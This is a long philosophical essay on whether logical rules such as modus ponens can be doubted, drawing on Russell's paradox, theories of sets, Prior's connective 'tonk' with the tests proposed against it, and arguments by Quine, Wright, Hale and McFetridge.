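∃y∀x(x ∈ y ↔ (x ∈ a ∧ φ(x)))

In words, if we already have a set a, there is a set of those members of a that satisfy the condition. Russell's argument no longer produces a contradiction. Let r be the set of members of a that are not members of themselves. If r were a member of a, it would be a member of itself if and only if it was not. So r is not a member of a. Since this holds for every set a, there is no set of all sets.

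Something similar happened to the concept "same size". Shapiro (2025), in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, describes two old principles about it: the part is smaller than the whole, and two collections are the same size if and only if we can pair off their members. The even numbers are only part of the whole numbers, but we can pair each whole number with its double, so the principles conflict. Cantor kept the pairing principle and dropped the other. Paolo Mancosu has since shown that one can consistently do the reverse, although the resulting theory is less elegant. This suggests that the old concept did not determine which principle to keep, and that mathematicians had to choose.

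If the old rules allowed people to derive anything, however, it is puzzling that most of what mathematicians had proved about sets survived the change. A defender can reply that mathematicians had used only harmless cases of comprehension. But then perhaps the concept only ever involved those cases. Michael Dummett, whom Shapiro quotes, also complained that to forbid a way of talking merely because it leads to contradiction is "to wield the big stick" and explains nothing.

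Shapiro thinks a replacement for the old notion does not need the kind of explanation Dummett wants. It should serve a purpose, such as providing one theory in which we can represent all of mathematics, and we can defend its axioms by how well they serve that purpose. He proposes this only tentatively. He thinks the old notion may have left some cases open rather than containing contradictory rules, and he doubts there is always a fact about whether a sharpened concept is the same as the original.

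If the concept was incoherent, the teacher understood "set" perfectly well, and the comprehension rule she taught was invalid. She would have thought that a colleague who doubted the rule didn't know what "set" meant, yet he would have been right to doubt it. This is the worst outcome for conceptual accounts of logic, because a rule could then be constitutive of a concept and still lead from truths to falsehoods. The teacher may have been reasonable to trust comprehension before 1902, since she had no evidence of a contradiction. But someone who accepts modus ponens because it is built into the concept "if" might likewise be relying on an invalid rule without any evidence against it.

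### The iterative conception

Kurt Gödel held that mathematicians had been using a coherent concept all along, the iterative conception of set. On this conception, sets come in stages, and each stage contains every set whose members come from earlier stages. The first stage contains only the empty set. The second also contains the set whose only member is the empty set. With these two sets as possible members, we get four sets at the next stage, then 16, then 65,536, and so on through infinitely many stages and beyond. A set's members always come before it, so no set is a member of itself. Russell's set would therefore contain every set, but it can't exist because all sets are never available as members at any one stage.

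In a passage that Shapiro quotes, Gödel argues that the sets of ordinary mathematics are sets of whole numbers, of real numbers, of functions and so on. We get all of them from objects we already have by repeatedly applying the operation "set of". He points out that even uncritical use of this concept has never led to a contradiction. This is the best argument for the view, and it easily explains why so much mathematics survived. Frege's contradiction came from a different idea, that of dividing everything into the things that meet a condition and those that do not.

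Martin (2018), in *Completeness or Incompleteness of Basic Mathematical Concepts*, explains what remains of comprehension on this view. Given some objects, for any property there is a set of those objects that have it. Gödel thought that for sets of whole numbers this principle might express the meaning of "set". If so, comprehension was almost right, and people forgot to mention the given objects. Luca Incurvati, whose 2020 defence of the iterative conception Tapia Navarro discusses, instead attributes the mistake to confusing a set with an object that stands for a property. Every property has an object that stands for it, so comprehension seems true of sets.

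The weak point of the iterative conception is the talk of stages. Sets do not exist in time, so nobody literally forms them one after another. *The concept of a set* (Weaver 2006) argues that if sets are merely the collections that appear in the hierarchy, the paradoxes return as paradoxes about collections. If instead every collection must be built from earlier things, we need to know what "built" means, and it is hard to see how anyone builds the collection of all subsets of an infinite set. Weber adds that the order of the stages continues past the finite numbers, which is the kind of order a theory of sets is supposed to explain. Priest grants for the sake of argument that a set depends on its members, but sees no reason why this dependence could not go back forever, with no first stage.

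Incurvati replies that we can understand the hierarchy well enough without a theory of dependence, and that we should accept the iterative conception because it does better overall than its rivals. Tapia Navarro objects that this gives no independent reason to think that sets depend on their members. The reply also does not show which concept people had in 1900, since the best conception available now may not be the one they were using then. Shapiro describes a collection of his favourite things that he adds to itself because it comforts him so much. Such a collection is not an iterative set, but we seem to understand him.

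On this view, the teacher had a coherent concept and misdescribed it. When she formed sets of numbers and functions in her research, she followed the restricted rule. Native speakers often misstate the grammar of their own language in a similar way. A conceptual account can then keep its claim that constitutive rules are trustworthy. But the teacher was sure that comprehension was constitutive, and reflecting on her concept did not show her otherwise. A philosopher who says that modus ponens is built into "if" might be making the same sort of mistake.

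Gödel's defence also works better for an ordinary mathematician than for a follower of Frege, who thought of a set as the extension of an arbitrary condition. Gödel did not deny that there was such a notion, but he thought mathematics did not need it. If the teacher learned about sets from the *Grundgesetze*, she probably had the incoherent concept after all.

### Keeping comprehension and changing the logic

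Priest and Weber accept comprehension and accept that Russell's set both is and is not a member of itself. They use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply every statement.

Weber's best argument is that comprehension, unlike the alternatives, explains what a set is. A set is a collection whose members share a condition. We can talk about all sets, and "is a set" seems as good a condition as any, so a theory with no set of all sets omits a collection. He does not object to mathematicians studying iterative sets, provided they admit that these are only some of the sets. He thinks the contradictions are part of the concept of a set and cannot be removed without destroying it.

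This approach requires a much weaker logic. Modus ponens fails in Priest's logic of paradox. Tapia Navarro explains that a set theory using only this logic cannot prove Cantor's theorem that every set has more subsets than members. Priest and Weber have therefore tried other kinds of "if" that obey modus ponens, but they must give up further principles to avoid Curry's paradox, which proves any conclusion without using negation. One of Weber's systems does prove Cantor's theorem, but Incurvati objects that the only justification for its extra rules is that they deliver the theorems Weber wants.

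He also thinks that some of these theories are not about sets at all. They use relevant logics, which require a connection between the two sides of a conditional. Since snow is white, the set of prime numbers should be the same as the set of things that are prime numbers and such that snow is white. But in a relevant logic "x is prime" does not in general imply "x is prime and snow is white", so one cannot prove that the sets are the same.

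Tapia Navarro answers each objection. He argues that it begs the question to demand that a naive theory recover classical mathematics, since it may have other aims. This is a little awkward, because Priest himself says that a good theory must not prove too little. Tapia Navarro also points out that Zermelo picked his axioms for their results, just as Weber picks his rules. That is fair to Zermelo, but the iterative conception later supplied a reason for separation: if all the members of a set are available at some stage, so is any selection from them. His last reply is that sets with the same members are still identical in a relevant theory, but that "having the same members" now requires a relevant connection between the conditions. This gives up a good deal, because comprehension was kept to preserve the ordinary concept of a set, and on that concept adding "and snow is white" to a condition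 makes no difference to the set.

If Priest and Weber are right, what the teacher told her students about sets was correct, and her mistake was to think that a contradiction implies everything. She had probably never questioned that. Before 1902 she would have thought anyone who doubted it was even more confused than someone who doubted comprehension.

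## Tonk and the tests for a coherent connective (from 1960)

Philosophers still dispute whether naive comprehension was ever part of the concept of a set. In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior published a simpler example that leaves no room for that dispute, because he made up the word himself. He introduced a connective, "tonk", whose meaning was supposed to be whatever these two rules gave it:

- Tonk introduction: from A, infer "A tonk B".
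- Tonk elimination: from "A tonk B", infer B.

A and B can be any sentences, so we can reason as follows:

1. Snow is white.
2. Snow is white tonk 2 + 2 = 5. (From 1, by tonk introduction.)
3. 2 + 2 = 5. (From 2, by tonk elimination.)

An introduction rule lets us infer a sentence containing the connective, and an elimination rule lets us infer something from such a sentence. Prior took tonk's introduction rule from "or" and its elimination rule from "and". Either rule would be harmless without the other. Russell's contradiction depends on several familiar rules, including modus ponens, so Priest and Weber could keep comprehension and change the logic. But the tonk derivation uses only tonk's own rules, so the problem seems to lie in them.

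Prior was attacking the view that rules of inference can give a connective its whole meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sentence Connectives in Formal Logic* (2010), he had Karl Popper and William Kneale in mind. A follower of this view might say that anyone who knows how to infer "A and B" from its two parts, and each part from the whole, fully understands "and". Prior pretended to agree. He wrote that tonk "promises to banish *falsche Spitzfindigkeit* from Logic for ever". The German phrase means "false subtlety" and comes from the title of Kant's essay on the syllogistic figures.

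Prior thought that a connective must already mean something before any rules can be right for it. If so, "if" has a meaning that does not come from modus ponens, and someone could grasp that meaning and still wonder whether the rule fits it. Philosophers who want the rules to supply the meaning, or who, like Boghossian, want possession of a concept to entitle a thinker to its rules, must explain what is wrong with tonk.

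### Stevenson's truth tables

J. T. Stevenson replied in 1961 that a connective's meaning can come from its truth table, and that its rules are acceptable if the table guarantees that they never lead from truth to falsehood. We can check whether tonk has such a table by seeing what its rules require in each case.

| A | B | A and B | A tonk B |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | true and false |
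| false | true | false | not settled |
| false | false | false | false |

The rules for "and" fix the truth value of "A and B" in every row. If both parts are true, "A and B" must be true, or the introduction rule would lead from truths to a falsehood. If either part is false, "A and B" must be false, or an elimination rule would lead from a truth to a falsehood. The rules for tonk conflict in the second row. Tonk introduction requires "A tonk B" to be true because A is true, while tonk elimination requires it to be false because B is false. In the third row, neither rule fixes its truth value.

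This is a good explanation of why tonk is bad, but it relies on a particular idea of meaning. *Stevenson's analysis of Problem of Tonk* traces the test's strength partly to the assumption that every sentence is either true or false. People who reject that assumption need not accept the test's conclusion about tonk. The test is also too strict, because some connectives that people understand, such as "because", have no truth table. Suppose the road is wet, it rained, and it is Tuesday. "The road is wet because it rained" may be true while "the road is wet because it is Tuesday" is false, even though the sentences joined by "because" are true in both cases.

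A more important example is "if" in intuitionistic logic. This logic grew out of L. E. J. Brouwer's view that a mathematical statement is true only if we can prove it. Intuitionists therefore do not assume that every statement is either true or false, and they will not infer A merely because "not A" leads to a contradiction. They accept modus ponens, but no two-valued table captures their "if".

### Belnap's two conditions

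In his 1962 paper *Tonk, Plonk and Plink*, Nuel Belnap defended the idea that rules can give a connective its meaning. He argued that we always add a connective to a language that already has sentences, and that we already have some view about which of them follow from which. The new rules have to respect that view. He proposed two conditions for such rules.

The new connective must be a conservative extension, meaning that it makes nothing newly derivable among sentences of the old vocabulary. New sentences that contain the connective, such as "snow is white tonk grass is green", may become derivable. Tonk fails this test because it lets us derive "2 + 2 = 5" from "snow is white". Neither sentence contains the word "tonk", and we could not derive one from the other without it.

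Belnap's other condition is uniqueness. Suppose two people introduce "and" and "&" with the same rules, and we put both into one language. From "A and B" we can infer A and we can infer B, and from those we can infer "A & B". The reverse works too, so the rules make the two words equivalent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a connective called "knot" that fails this condition. We may infer "A knot B" from A and B together, and we may infer C from "A knot B" if C follows from A and also follows from B. Both "and" and "or" obey these rules, so the rules do not determine whether knot is one of them or something else. Knot is still conservative, because in a language that already has "or", we can read every "knot" as "or" and never derive anything new.

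Tonk passes the uniqueness condition, but only because anything follows from anything once we have tonk. Only the conservativeness condition rules tonk out.

Being conservative is not enough to make a connective acceptable. Logicians have found pairs of connectives that are each conservative when added to a certain logic alone, but not when added together. So two people could each add a harmless connective to their language and then be unable to combine the two languages. Other connectives are conservative over the intuitionistic logic of "and", "or", "if" and "not", but stop being so when "all" and "some" are added.

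### Dummett's harmony

Michael Dummett looked for tonk's fault in the relation between its rules. The idea goes back to Gerhard Gentzen, who devised the modern system of introduction and elimination rules in the 1930s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof-Theoretic Semantics*, Gentzen compared introduction rules to definitions and elimination rules to their consequences. Dummett called the fit between the two kinds of rule "harmony". Roughly, an elimination rule should let us infer no more from a sentence than the introduction rule required us to establish first.

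Dag Prawitz had made this precise in 1965. Suppose that someone introduces a connective and immediately eliminates it. If the rules are in harmony, this is a detour, and she could have reached the same conclusion without it. Take "and":

1. It is cold. (From the thermometer.)
2. It is wet. (From the rain gauge.)
3. It is cold and it is wet. (From 1 and 2.)
4. It is cold. (From 3.)

We can remove the detour by deleting lines 2, 3 and 4, because line 1 already gives the conclusion. If line 4 is "it is wet", we keep line 2 instead.

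With tonk, such a detour cannot be removed. Suppose we see that snow is white, use the introduction rule to infer "snow is white tonk 2 + 2 = 5", and then use the elimination rule to infer "2 + 2 = 5". To remove the detour, we would need to derive "2 + 2 = 5" directly from our observation that snow is white, which does not support it. The elimination rule lets us infer the second part of a tonk sentence, but the introduction rule requires us to have established only the first.

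Tonk could be repaired by keeping its introduction rule and pairing it with a matching elimination rule, from "A tonk B" to A. Introducing tonk and then eliminating it would then be a removable detour from A back to A, and "A tonk B" would mean A. This is why Prior's example does not refute Gentzen, who thought the introduction rules alone fix a connective's meaning. Dummett's example "boche" has the same fault as tonk, since the evidence that Hans is German contains no evidence that he is cruel.

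Modus ponens passes the test. It is the elimination rule for "if", and the introduction rule is conditional proof, in which we suppose A, derive B, and conclude "if A then B", which no longer depends on the supposition. In a detour, we derive B from the supposition A, conclude "if A then B", and then use modus ponens with a separate derivation of A to get B. To remove the detour, we replace the supposition with the derivation of A and continue to B as before. We could therefore have reached B without modus ponens.

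That counts in favour of modus ponens, but it covers only conditionals that people reach by conditional proof. Boghossian probably relied on a concert programme for his belief that if today is the 20th, Martha Argerich is playing. Dummett needed what he called the "fundamental assumption", that whenever we are entitled to a complex statement, we could have reached it by a derivation ending in the introduction rule for its main connective. This is a theorem for intuitionistic derivations that depend on no assumptions, but it is much harder to believe about statements that people learn from sources such as concert programmes.

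### Classical negation and Peirce's law

Classical negation shows that conservativeness can also count against a connective that most mathematicians use every day. Start with a language whose only connective is "if", governed by conditional proof and modus ponens. Classical and intuitionistic logicians both accept these rules. Then consider Peirce's law, named after C. S. Peirce:

((A → B) → A) → A

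Classical logicians regard it as a law of logic that if A follows from "if A then B", then A. The two rules for "if" do not yield this law. To see why, suppose that a mathematician has not proved A on Monday, proves it on Tuesday, and never proves B. Let a simple statement hold from the day she proves it, and let "if A then B" hold on a given day only if, on that day and every later day, B holds whenever A does.

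On Tuesday A holds without B, so "if A then B" holds on neither day. Because its first part never holds, "if (if A then B) then A" holds on Monday. But A does not hold on Monday, so Peirce's law fails then. From statements that hold on a day, conditional proof and modus ponens lead only to statements that also hold on that day, so they cannot yield Peirce's law.

Now add classical "not", with a rule that lets us infer A if the supposition "not A" leads to a contradiction, and let anything follow from a contradiction. We can then reason as follows:

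1. Suppose (A → B) → A.
2. Suppose not A.
3. Suppose A. This contradicts line 2, so B follows.
4. A → B. (From line 3, by conditional proof. This no longer depends on supposing A.)
5. A. (From 1 and 4, by modus ponens.)
6. Lines 2 and 5 contradict each other, so A follows without the supposition in line 2.
7. ((A → B) → A) → A. (By conditional proof, from the supposition in line 1.)

The conclusion contains no "not", and we could not derive it before. So classical negation fails Belnap's test, just as tonk does.

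An intuitionist may take this as evidence against classical negation. A classical logician will reply that Peirce's law was valid all along and that the original rules for "if" were incomplete. The conservativeness test cannot settle the dispute, because its result depends on which rules we start with. If we start with classical "not" and then add the rules for "if", nothing new becomes derivable among the sentences without "if", so the addition passes the test.

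Harmony seems to favour the intuitionist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in Gentzen's system of introduction and elimination rules, classical logic needs a rule of indirect proof, which spoils the symmetry between the two kinds of rule. Dummett saw this as a serious difficulty for classical logic. But Gentzen also devised a system in which an argument can have several conclusions, at least one of which must be true if the premises are. In that system the classical rules for "not" match each other, and the corresponding rules for "if" yield Peirce's law without using any rule for "not". The classical logician can therefore blame the asymmetry on the requirement that every argument have just one conclusion.

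The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why the intuitionist cannot accept a language with separate words for the two negations, "not-i" for her own and "not-c" for the classical logician's. The rules for "not-i" let us infer "not-i A" whenever supposing A leads to a contradiction. If we have "not-c A", supposing A does lead to one, so "not-i A" follows. The reverse inference works in the same way, so the two words are interchangeable. Adding "not-c" therefore changes the logic of the intuitionist's own negation, because she now has to accept the step from "not-i not-i A" to A, which she wanted to reject.

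### Logics in which tonk does no harm

The derivation of "2 + 2 = 5" relies on tonk's rules and on transitivity, the assumption that if B follows from A, and C follows from B, then C follows from A. Belnap had noticed that tonk is disastrous only if we can always chain inferences in this way, but he did not construct a logic without transitivity. Roy Cook constructed one in *What's wrong with tonk(?)* (2005).

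Cook allows a sentence to be true, false, both or neither. "A tonk B" is true exactly when A is true, and false exactly when B is false. The two bad rows of tonk's truth table then become ordinary cases. When A is only true and B is only false, "A tonk B" is both, and when A is only false and B is only true, it is neither. An argument is valid if it always preserves truth from premises to conclusion, or if it always preserves falsity from the conclusion back to some premise. Tonk introduction preserves truth and tonk elimination preserves falsity backwards, so both rules are valid. But the argument from "snow is white" to "2 + 2 = 5" preserves neither truth nor falsity in this way, so it is invalid.

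Estrada-González and Romero-Rodríguez (2025), in *How we learned to stop worrying and love tonk*, find this definition of validity contrived. Without tonk in the language, either half of it would pick out the same valid arguments, so the only reason to join them is to make room for tonk. This objection seems right. They propose a logic with only three truth values: true, false and both. "A tonk B" is true if either part is true and false if either part is false. An argument is invalid only if its premises could be simply true while its conclusion is simply false. Tonk's rules are again valid, but an arbitrary B still does not follow from an arbitrary A. Every classically valid argument remains valid, including modus ponens, but valid arguments cannot always be chained together.

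A less technical way to see how this could be reasonable starts from Greg Restall's suggestion that, when B follows from A, it is incoherent to accept A while rejecting B. Consider someone who accepts that snow is white and rejects "2 + 2 = 5". She cannot coherently reject "snow is white tonk 2 + 2 = 5", because it follows from "snow is white" by tonk introduction. She cannot coherently accept it either, because "2 + 2 = 5" follows from it by tonk elimination. So she should do neither. This makes her original position incoherent only if a coherent person must always be able to accept or reject any further sentence, which is the assumption behind chaining.

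David Ripley takes a similarly relaxed view of tonk in *Anything Goes* (2015), which argues that any rules for using a word on the left and right sides of an argument can specify legitimate vocabulary. He thinks this also bears on the paradoxes about truth and sets, and perhaps most of all on the paradox of the heap, where each step from ten thousand grains to one might be valid while the whole chain is not.

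Andreas Fjellstad's *How a Semantics for Tonk Should Be* (2015) shows that the simplest system of rules for tonk without chaining does not yield every argument that is valid by Cook's definition. Giving up chaining also does not make every strange connective safe. Bonnay and Simmenauer's *Tonk Strikes Back* (2005) describes one, "blonk," that does damage as long as every sentence follows from itself.

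Still, the main objection to these logics is that they restrict the chaining of inferences. A proof is a long chain of inferences, and mathematicians could not get far if they had to check at each step whether the earlier steps still counted. The three-possibility logic limits the damage, because one can still safely chain arguments whose sentences do not contain "tonk". But this helps only someone who knows which word causes trouble, and few mathematicians in 1900 knew to be careful with "set".

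### Warren's speakers of Tonklish

Jared Warren defends tonk without changing the logic. In *Talking with Tonkers* he argues that any collection of rules can give an expression a meaning, and that rules which do so are automatically valid. Prior's example appears to refute this, since tonk's rules let us infer "2 + 2 = 5" from "snow is white". Warren replies that this is a problem only if we translate the language of tonk users, which he calls Tonklish, into English word for word.

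People who really followed tonk's rules would infer every sentence from every other. If rules of inference determine meaning, their sentence "2 + 2 = 5" can hardly mean what ours does, since they would assert it on the basis of any sentence at all. They would therefore not be making a mistake in arithmetic when they asserted it. Perhaps all their sentences would mean the same trivial thing. On this view, someone who adds tonk to English stops speaking English rather than discovering that 2 + 2 = 5.

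This position is consistent, and it seems plausible about people who use tonk without restraint. It is less plausible about people who accept bad rules without following them everywhere. Frege accepted Basic Law V, from which everything follows in classical logic, but he did not assert everything. When Russell's letter informed him of the contradiction, he concluded that the law was false. It is hard to believe that every sentence of the *Grundgesetze* was trivially true until then. Warren could reply that Frege's willingness to give up the law shows that it did not determine what he meant. But then we need a way to tell which accepted rules determine meaning, and the mathematics teacher of 1900 could not tell whether comprehension was one of them.

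If Warren is right, a rule that gives "if" its meaning cannot be invalid. This does not settle doubts about modus ponens, because tonk's rules are valid in Tonklish for the same reason, and Tonklish is useless for saying anything. A person who worries that "if" is like "tonk" would not be much reassured to hear that all her sentences are true, because she wants to use them to describe things like concerts and calendars.

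### Testing a logic with itself

All of these tests use some logic. Stevenson's test requires reasoning about the rows of a truth table, much as in Boghossian's rule-circular argument for modus ponens. Belnap's test requires an existing language and trust in what follows from what in it. If that language already contains tonk, any new connective will be conservative, because everything is already derivable. Dummett's test looks only at the connective's own rules, but to remove a detour through "if" we attach a derivation of A to a derivation that begins with A. This step is an instance of chaining, which Cook and Ripley do not always allow.

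We can still test "if" by removing it from the language and adding it again. It is conservative over classical "not", so any contradiction that the rules for "if" produced there would have been derivable without them. But the proof of this repeatedly uses modus ponens, in steps such as "if the rules preserve truth, then nothing new is derivable; they do preserve truth; so nothing new is derivable". Someone who already suspects modus ponens has no better reason to trust that proof than to trust the rule. A tonk user could likewise start from "snow is white" and prove both that tonk passes every test and that it fails.

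Finding a fault requires much less. A tonk user can see, without a theory of conservativeness, that a three-line derivation has taken her from something she believes to something she rejects. If someone produced a similar derivation using only conditional proof and modus ponens, we would have an excellent reason to doubt the concept "if". Nobody has, and anyone who trusts reasoning with truth tables can use the table for "if" to show that no such derivation exists. The closest case is Curry's paradox, in which the rules for "if" and naive comprehension together prove any conclusion. Most logicians blame comprehension, because they had other reasons to give it up and would find it much harder to do without "if".

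## Arguments that every doubt relies on some logic (from 1978)

W. V. Quine thought that experience could give us reason to change any law of logic. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), he wrote that "no statement is immune to revision". Some people had proposed dropping the law of excluded middle to simplify quantum mechanics, and Quine saw no difference in principle between that and the change from Ptolemy's astronomy to Kepler's. He thought a person's beliefs form a web and are tested against experience together. When an observation conflicts with the web, she has to change some belief, usually one near the edge, such as a belief about the weather, but she could change a law of logic instead.

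Hilary Putnam had agreed with Quine that there are no absolute a priori truths, meaning truths we can know without relying on experience, as Öberg (2011) explains in *Hilary Putnam on Meaning and Necessity*. But in 1978 Putnam published *There Is at Least One A Priori Truth*, which took its example from logic. Other philosophers have since tried to put more of logic beyond revision, starting from Sheffer's predicament. If a reasoned doubt about logic must itself use logic, perhaps nobody can reasonably doubt the rules that all such doubts rely on.

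### When the evidence goes against a theory

Suppose a theory of tides predicts, by our usual logic, that if the moon is full tonight, the sea will reach the harbour wall tomorrow. The moon is full, but the sea stops a metre short of the wall. Quine would let us blame the theory, the logic or the measurement. We could also doubt that the prediction follows from the theory by that logic. If it does not follow, the theory does not conflict with what we observed, and we have nothing to revise.

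Crispin Wright, Bob Hale and Stewart Shapiro published versions of an argument against Quine between 1986 and 2000. *Logic and the Laws of Thought* sets out Hale's version, which concerns how we choose what to revise. Quine tells us to compare possible webs of belief and pick the one that fits experience best. But we cannot say how well a web fits experience unless we know what follows from it. If claims about what follows from what are also open to revision, we must first compare webs that include them with webs that do not. That comparison relies on further claims of the same kind, so we can never finish choosing what to revise.

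Quine has a fairly good answer. A belief can be open to revision without being in question now. An optometrist testing your eyes takes for granted which letters are on her chart, but she can check the chart another day. Wright uses this example himself in *Making Exceptions*, then asks how we could be justified in believing that the prediction follows. For Quine, a logical belief gets its support from long use in successful science. But perhaps nobody has ever derived this prediction about the harbour wall before, so the belief that it follows has no record of success. We could reply that the inference fits a pattern with a good record, but the belief that it fits is also new. Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the 'Adoption Problem' and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, conclude that Quine's claim that experience can confirm basic logical principles needs significant qualification.

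Wright has another argument, about giving up a rule of logic. Suppose we use modus ponens to derive the conflict between the theory and the sea, and then blame modus ponens for it. Wright calls the rule "an unreliable witness to its own unreliability", because if we no longer trust it, we no longer have reason to think that there was a conflict.

Wright considers an objection he credits to Joshua Schechter. Suppose a witness says under oath that he is unreliable. If he is reliable, his statement is true, so he is unreliable. He is therefore unreliable either way, and we can accept his statement without trusting him. Wright replies that modus ponens is never the only thing that could be at fault. If it is sound, the derivation shows that something else is wrong, such as the theory of tides.

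This seems right about tides, but only because there is something other than logic to blame. The tonk derivation has only one premise, that snow is white, and nobody will blame that. In a similar derivation for "if", the rules for "if" would be the thing to blame, as the witness was in the tide case. Wright does not deny this. He argues against revising logic because of observations, and says a paradox would give us reasons of a different kind.

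Wright also leaves Quine some room to question basic rules. We can rewrite many rules as axioms and test them, but we still need modus ponens and universal instantiation (the rule that takes us from "everything is F" to "this is F") to derive anything from an axiom. We might still find evidence against the unrestricted forms of these two rules while reasoning only with restricted ones, such as modus ponens limited to statements without vague words like "heap". Wright concludes that we can adjust the two rules but cannot rationally abandon them altogether.

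### Putnam's principle

Putnam's example of an a priori truth was that not every statement is both true and false. This is much weaker than the principle of contradiction, which says that no statement is both. Even Priest can accept it, since he thinks only some statements are both. Manley Thompson took up the idea in 1981, and Leech discusses it in the form "not every statement is true". The two versions are nearly equivalent. If every statement were true, "snow is white" and "snow is not white" would both be true, and so would every other statement and its negation.

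Thompson asks us to imagine that we had to accept every statement as true. He argues that to imagine this, we must take it to be true that we reject the principle and false that we accept it, and so we already assume that not every statement is true. Leech objects to the step where we take it to be false that we accept the principle. If every statement is true in the imagined situation, then it is true both that we reject the principle and that we accept it. Thompson assumes that these exclude each other, but the imagined person does not believe that. Leech adds that people do not imagine everything that follows from what they imagine.

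She offers a simpler argument. Suppose the statement "not every statement is true" is not true. Then at least one statement is not true, namely that one. So not every statement is true. Anyone who seriously considers that the principle might not be true will therefore soon accept it.

As Leech admits, this argument relies on the rules for "every" and "some". Someone could doubt those rules instead, so the argument does not show that the principle defends itself. It also does not apply to someone who thinks that everything is true, because she accepts the principle along with its negation rather than supposing that it is untrue.

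Still, it is hard to see what could count as a reason for her view. A reason supports some statements and counts against others, and if every statement were true, it would have nothing to count against. Perhaps this is what Thompson meant by calling the principle a presupposition of thought and explanation. The principle is the best candidate so far for something nobody can rationally doubt, although a sceptic could still suspect that one of its concepts is incoherent, and the liar sentence gives her some reason to suspect this of "true".

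But Putnam's principle does not protect modus ponens from doubt, and it is useful to people who doubt a rule. When a tonk user sees that she can derive every statement from "snow is white", she needs only this principle to conclude that at least one of her rules has led her from a truth to something untrue.

### Rules for "if" and "all"

Hale (2002), in *Basic Logical Knowledge*, tries to defend modus ponens itself. He starts from the idea that understanding "if" consists partly in accepting simple cases of modus ponens. On this view, someone who thinks she has found a simple case in which the rule fails has misunderstood "if". Hale restricts the claim to simple cases because Vann McGee had proposed counterexamples in which one conditional contains another.

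Hale recognizes that tonk seems to undermine this argument. Understanding "tonk" arguably means accepting its two rules, so by the same reasoning, someone who thinks that "A tonk B" could be true while B is false has misunderstood "tonk". Yet doubts about tonk are reasonable. If this defence does not work for the tonk rules, it is unclear why it should work for modus ponens.

He replies that we do not need a counterexample to doubt the tonk rules. We can reason about them using other rules, for instance like this:

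1. The tonk rules allow every step from a statement A to "A tonk B".
2. The step from "snow is white" to "snow is white tonk 2 + 2 = 5" is of that kind.
3. So the rules allow it.
4. The tonk rules also allow every step from "A tonk B" to B.
5. The step from "snow is white tonk 2 + 2 = 5" to "2 + 2 = 5" is of that kind.
6. So the rules allow it.
7. So the rules allow us to get from "snow is white", which is true, to "2 + 2 = 5", which is false.

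This reasoning describes the tonk rules without using them. Line 1 means that for all steps, if a step is of a certain kind, the tonk rules allow it. So we use the rules for "all" and "if" to reach lines 3 and 6. Hale thinks we must simply see that lines 2 and 5 are true. If we had to infer that a step has a certain form, we would face a regress like the one in Carroll's dialogue.

Someone who wants to doubt modus ponens cannot easily avoid using it. Hale points out that every rule of inference is general and conditional, since it permits us to draw a conclusion of one form if we have premises of another. He infers that anyone who reasons explicitly about any rule must use the rules for "all" and "if". He calls these rules a "minimal kit" and suspects it should also include some form of reductio ad absurdum.

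Hale thinks a doubter who used modus ponens to argue that modus ponens is unsound would not be entitled to her conclusion. If the rule is unsound, she has reached a true belief by bad reasoning. With most rules she could argue, "This rule led me to a contradiction; any rule that does so is unsound; so this one is unsound." But that argument uses the rules for "any" and "if", so it does not help her if she doubts those rules.

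The weakest part of Hale's case is his treatment of counterexamples. Suppose someone claims to have found a modus ponens inference with true premises and a false conclusion. She infers that modus ponens does not always preserve truth. That step seems to rely on the rules for "some" and "not" rather than on modus ponens. Hale would say that she has misunderstood "if". But someone who has reached line 7 must think that at least one tonk rule sometimes fails to preserve truth, and she has not misunderstood "tonk". So believing that a rule has counterexamples does not always show misunderstanding, even if learning the word involves accepting the rule.

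Leech thinks Hale doesn't need his theory of understanding, because even recognising a counterexample takes some reasoning. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow that the reasoning uses modus ponens. Hale might reply that the doubter's reasoning, fully spelled out, includes the premise "if a rule is valid, all its instances preserve truth", so she needs rules for "if". But Carroll's regress shows that a reasoner need not add a conditional premise for every step.

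Hale's kit would also do little to protect the concept "if" itself from doubt. He says that we could express conditionals in other ways, such as "not both p and not q". Someone who suspects that "if" is incoherent could therefore stop using it and state her suspicion with "not both". Her substitute would still obey something very like modus ponens, so she would still rely on the kit. But she would have doubted "if" without using it, much as mathematicians now use a different concept of set to explain what is wrong with the naive one.

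### The same rule every time?

Hale admits that even if every reasoned doubt relies on some rule, it does not follow that they all rely on the same one. A grocer with three sets of scales has to trust some scales whenever she makes a check, but she can check each set against the other two. Hale believes that logic is different, because all rules are general and conditional, but he does not claim to have proved it.

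Philosophers disagree about the similar question of whether there are logical abilities that every rational creature must have. Christopher Cherniak argued that a rational creature must be able to make some inferences, but no particular one. *The Universality of Logic* defends the view that there are such abilities.

*Logic and the Laws of Thought* fills the gap in Hale's argument with one by Ian McFetridge, published posthumously in 1990. McFetridge says that believing a rule necessarily preserves truth means being prepared to use it in reasoning from any supposition. González Varela (2013), in *El nihilismo modal frente al argumento de McFetridge*, contrasts this with our attitude to laws of nature. When we think about actual rockets, we rely on the principle that nothing travels faster than light, but we may stop using it if we suppose that the laws of nature had been different.

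McFetridge then considers a sceptic who thinks that every rule fails under some supposition. She may be able to say when a given rule fails. For example, she might think that modus ponens fails only if some words are vague. She should then accept the rule "if no words are vague, use modus ponens", which by her own account holds under every supposition. This contradicts her view that no rule does.

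Or perhaps she cannot say when the rule fails. Suppose she is an engineer and wants to know what would happen if the main cable of a bridge snapped. For all she knows, modus ponens fails under this supposition. To find out, she would have to reason about what would be the case if the cable snapped. She cannot use modus ponens for this, since its reliability is in question, and the same is true of every other rule she might use. McFetridge concludes that she cannot reason from suppositions at all. Since we do reason from them, we must believe that at least one rule holds under every supposition.

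Arif Ahmed objected that everyone faces this regress, including people who believe that some rules never fail. Hale replied that the believer does not have to check her rule separately for each supposition, because she already has reason to think that it holds under all of them. González Varela agrees, and suggests that her reason comes from examining the form of the rule and the concepts in it. This defence depends largely on whether examining concepts gives her such a reason, and examining the concept of a set did not show the mathematics teacher of 1900 that comprehension could fail.

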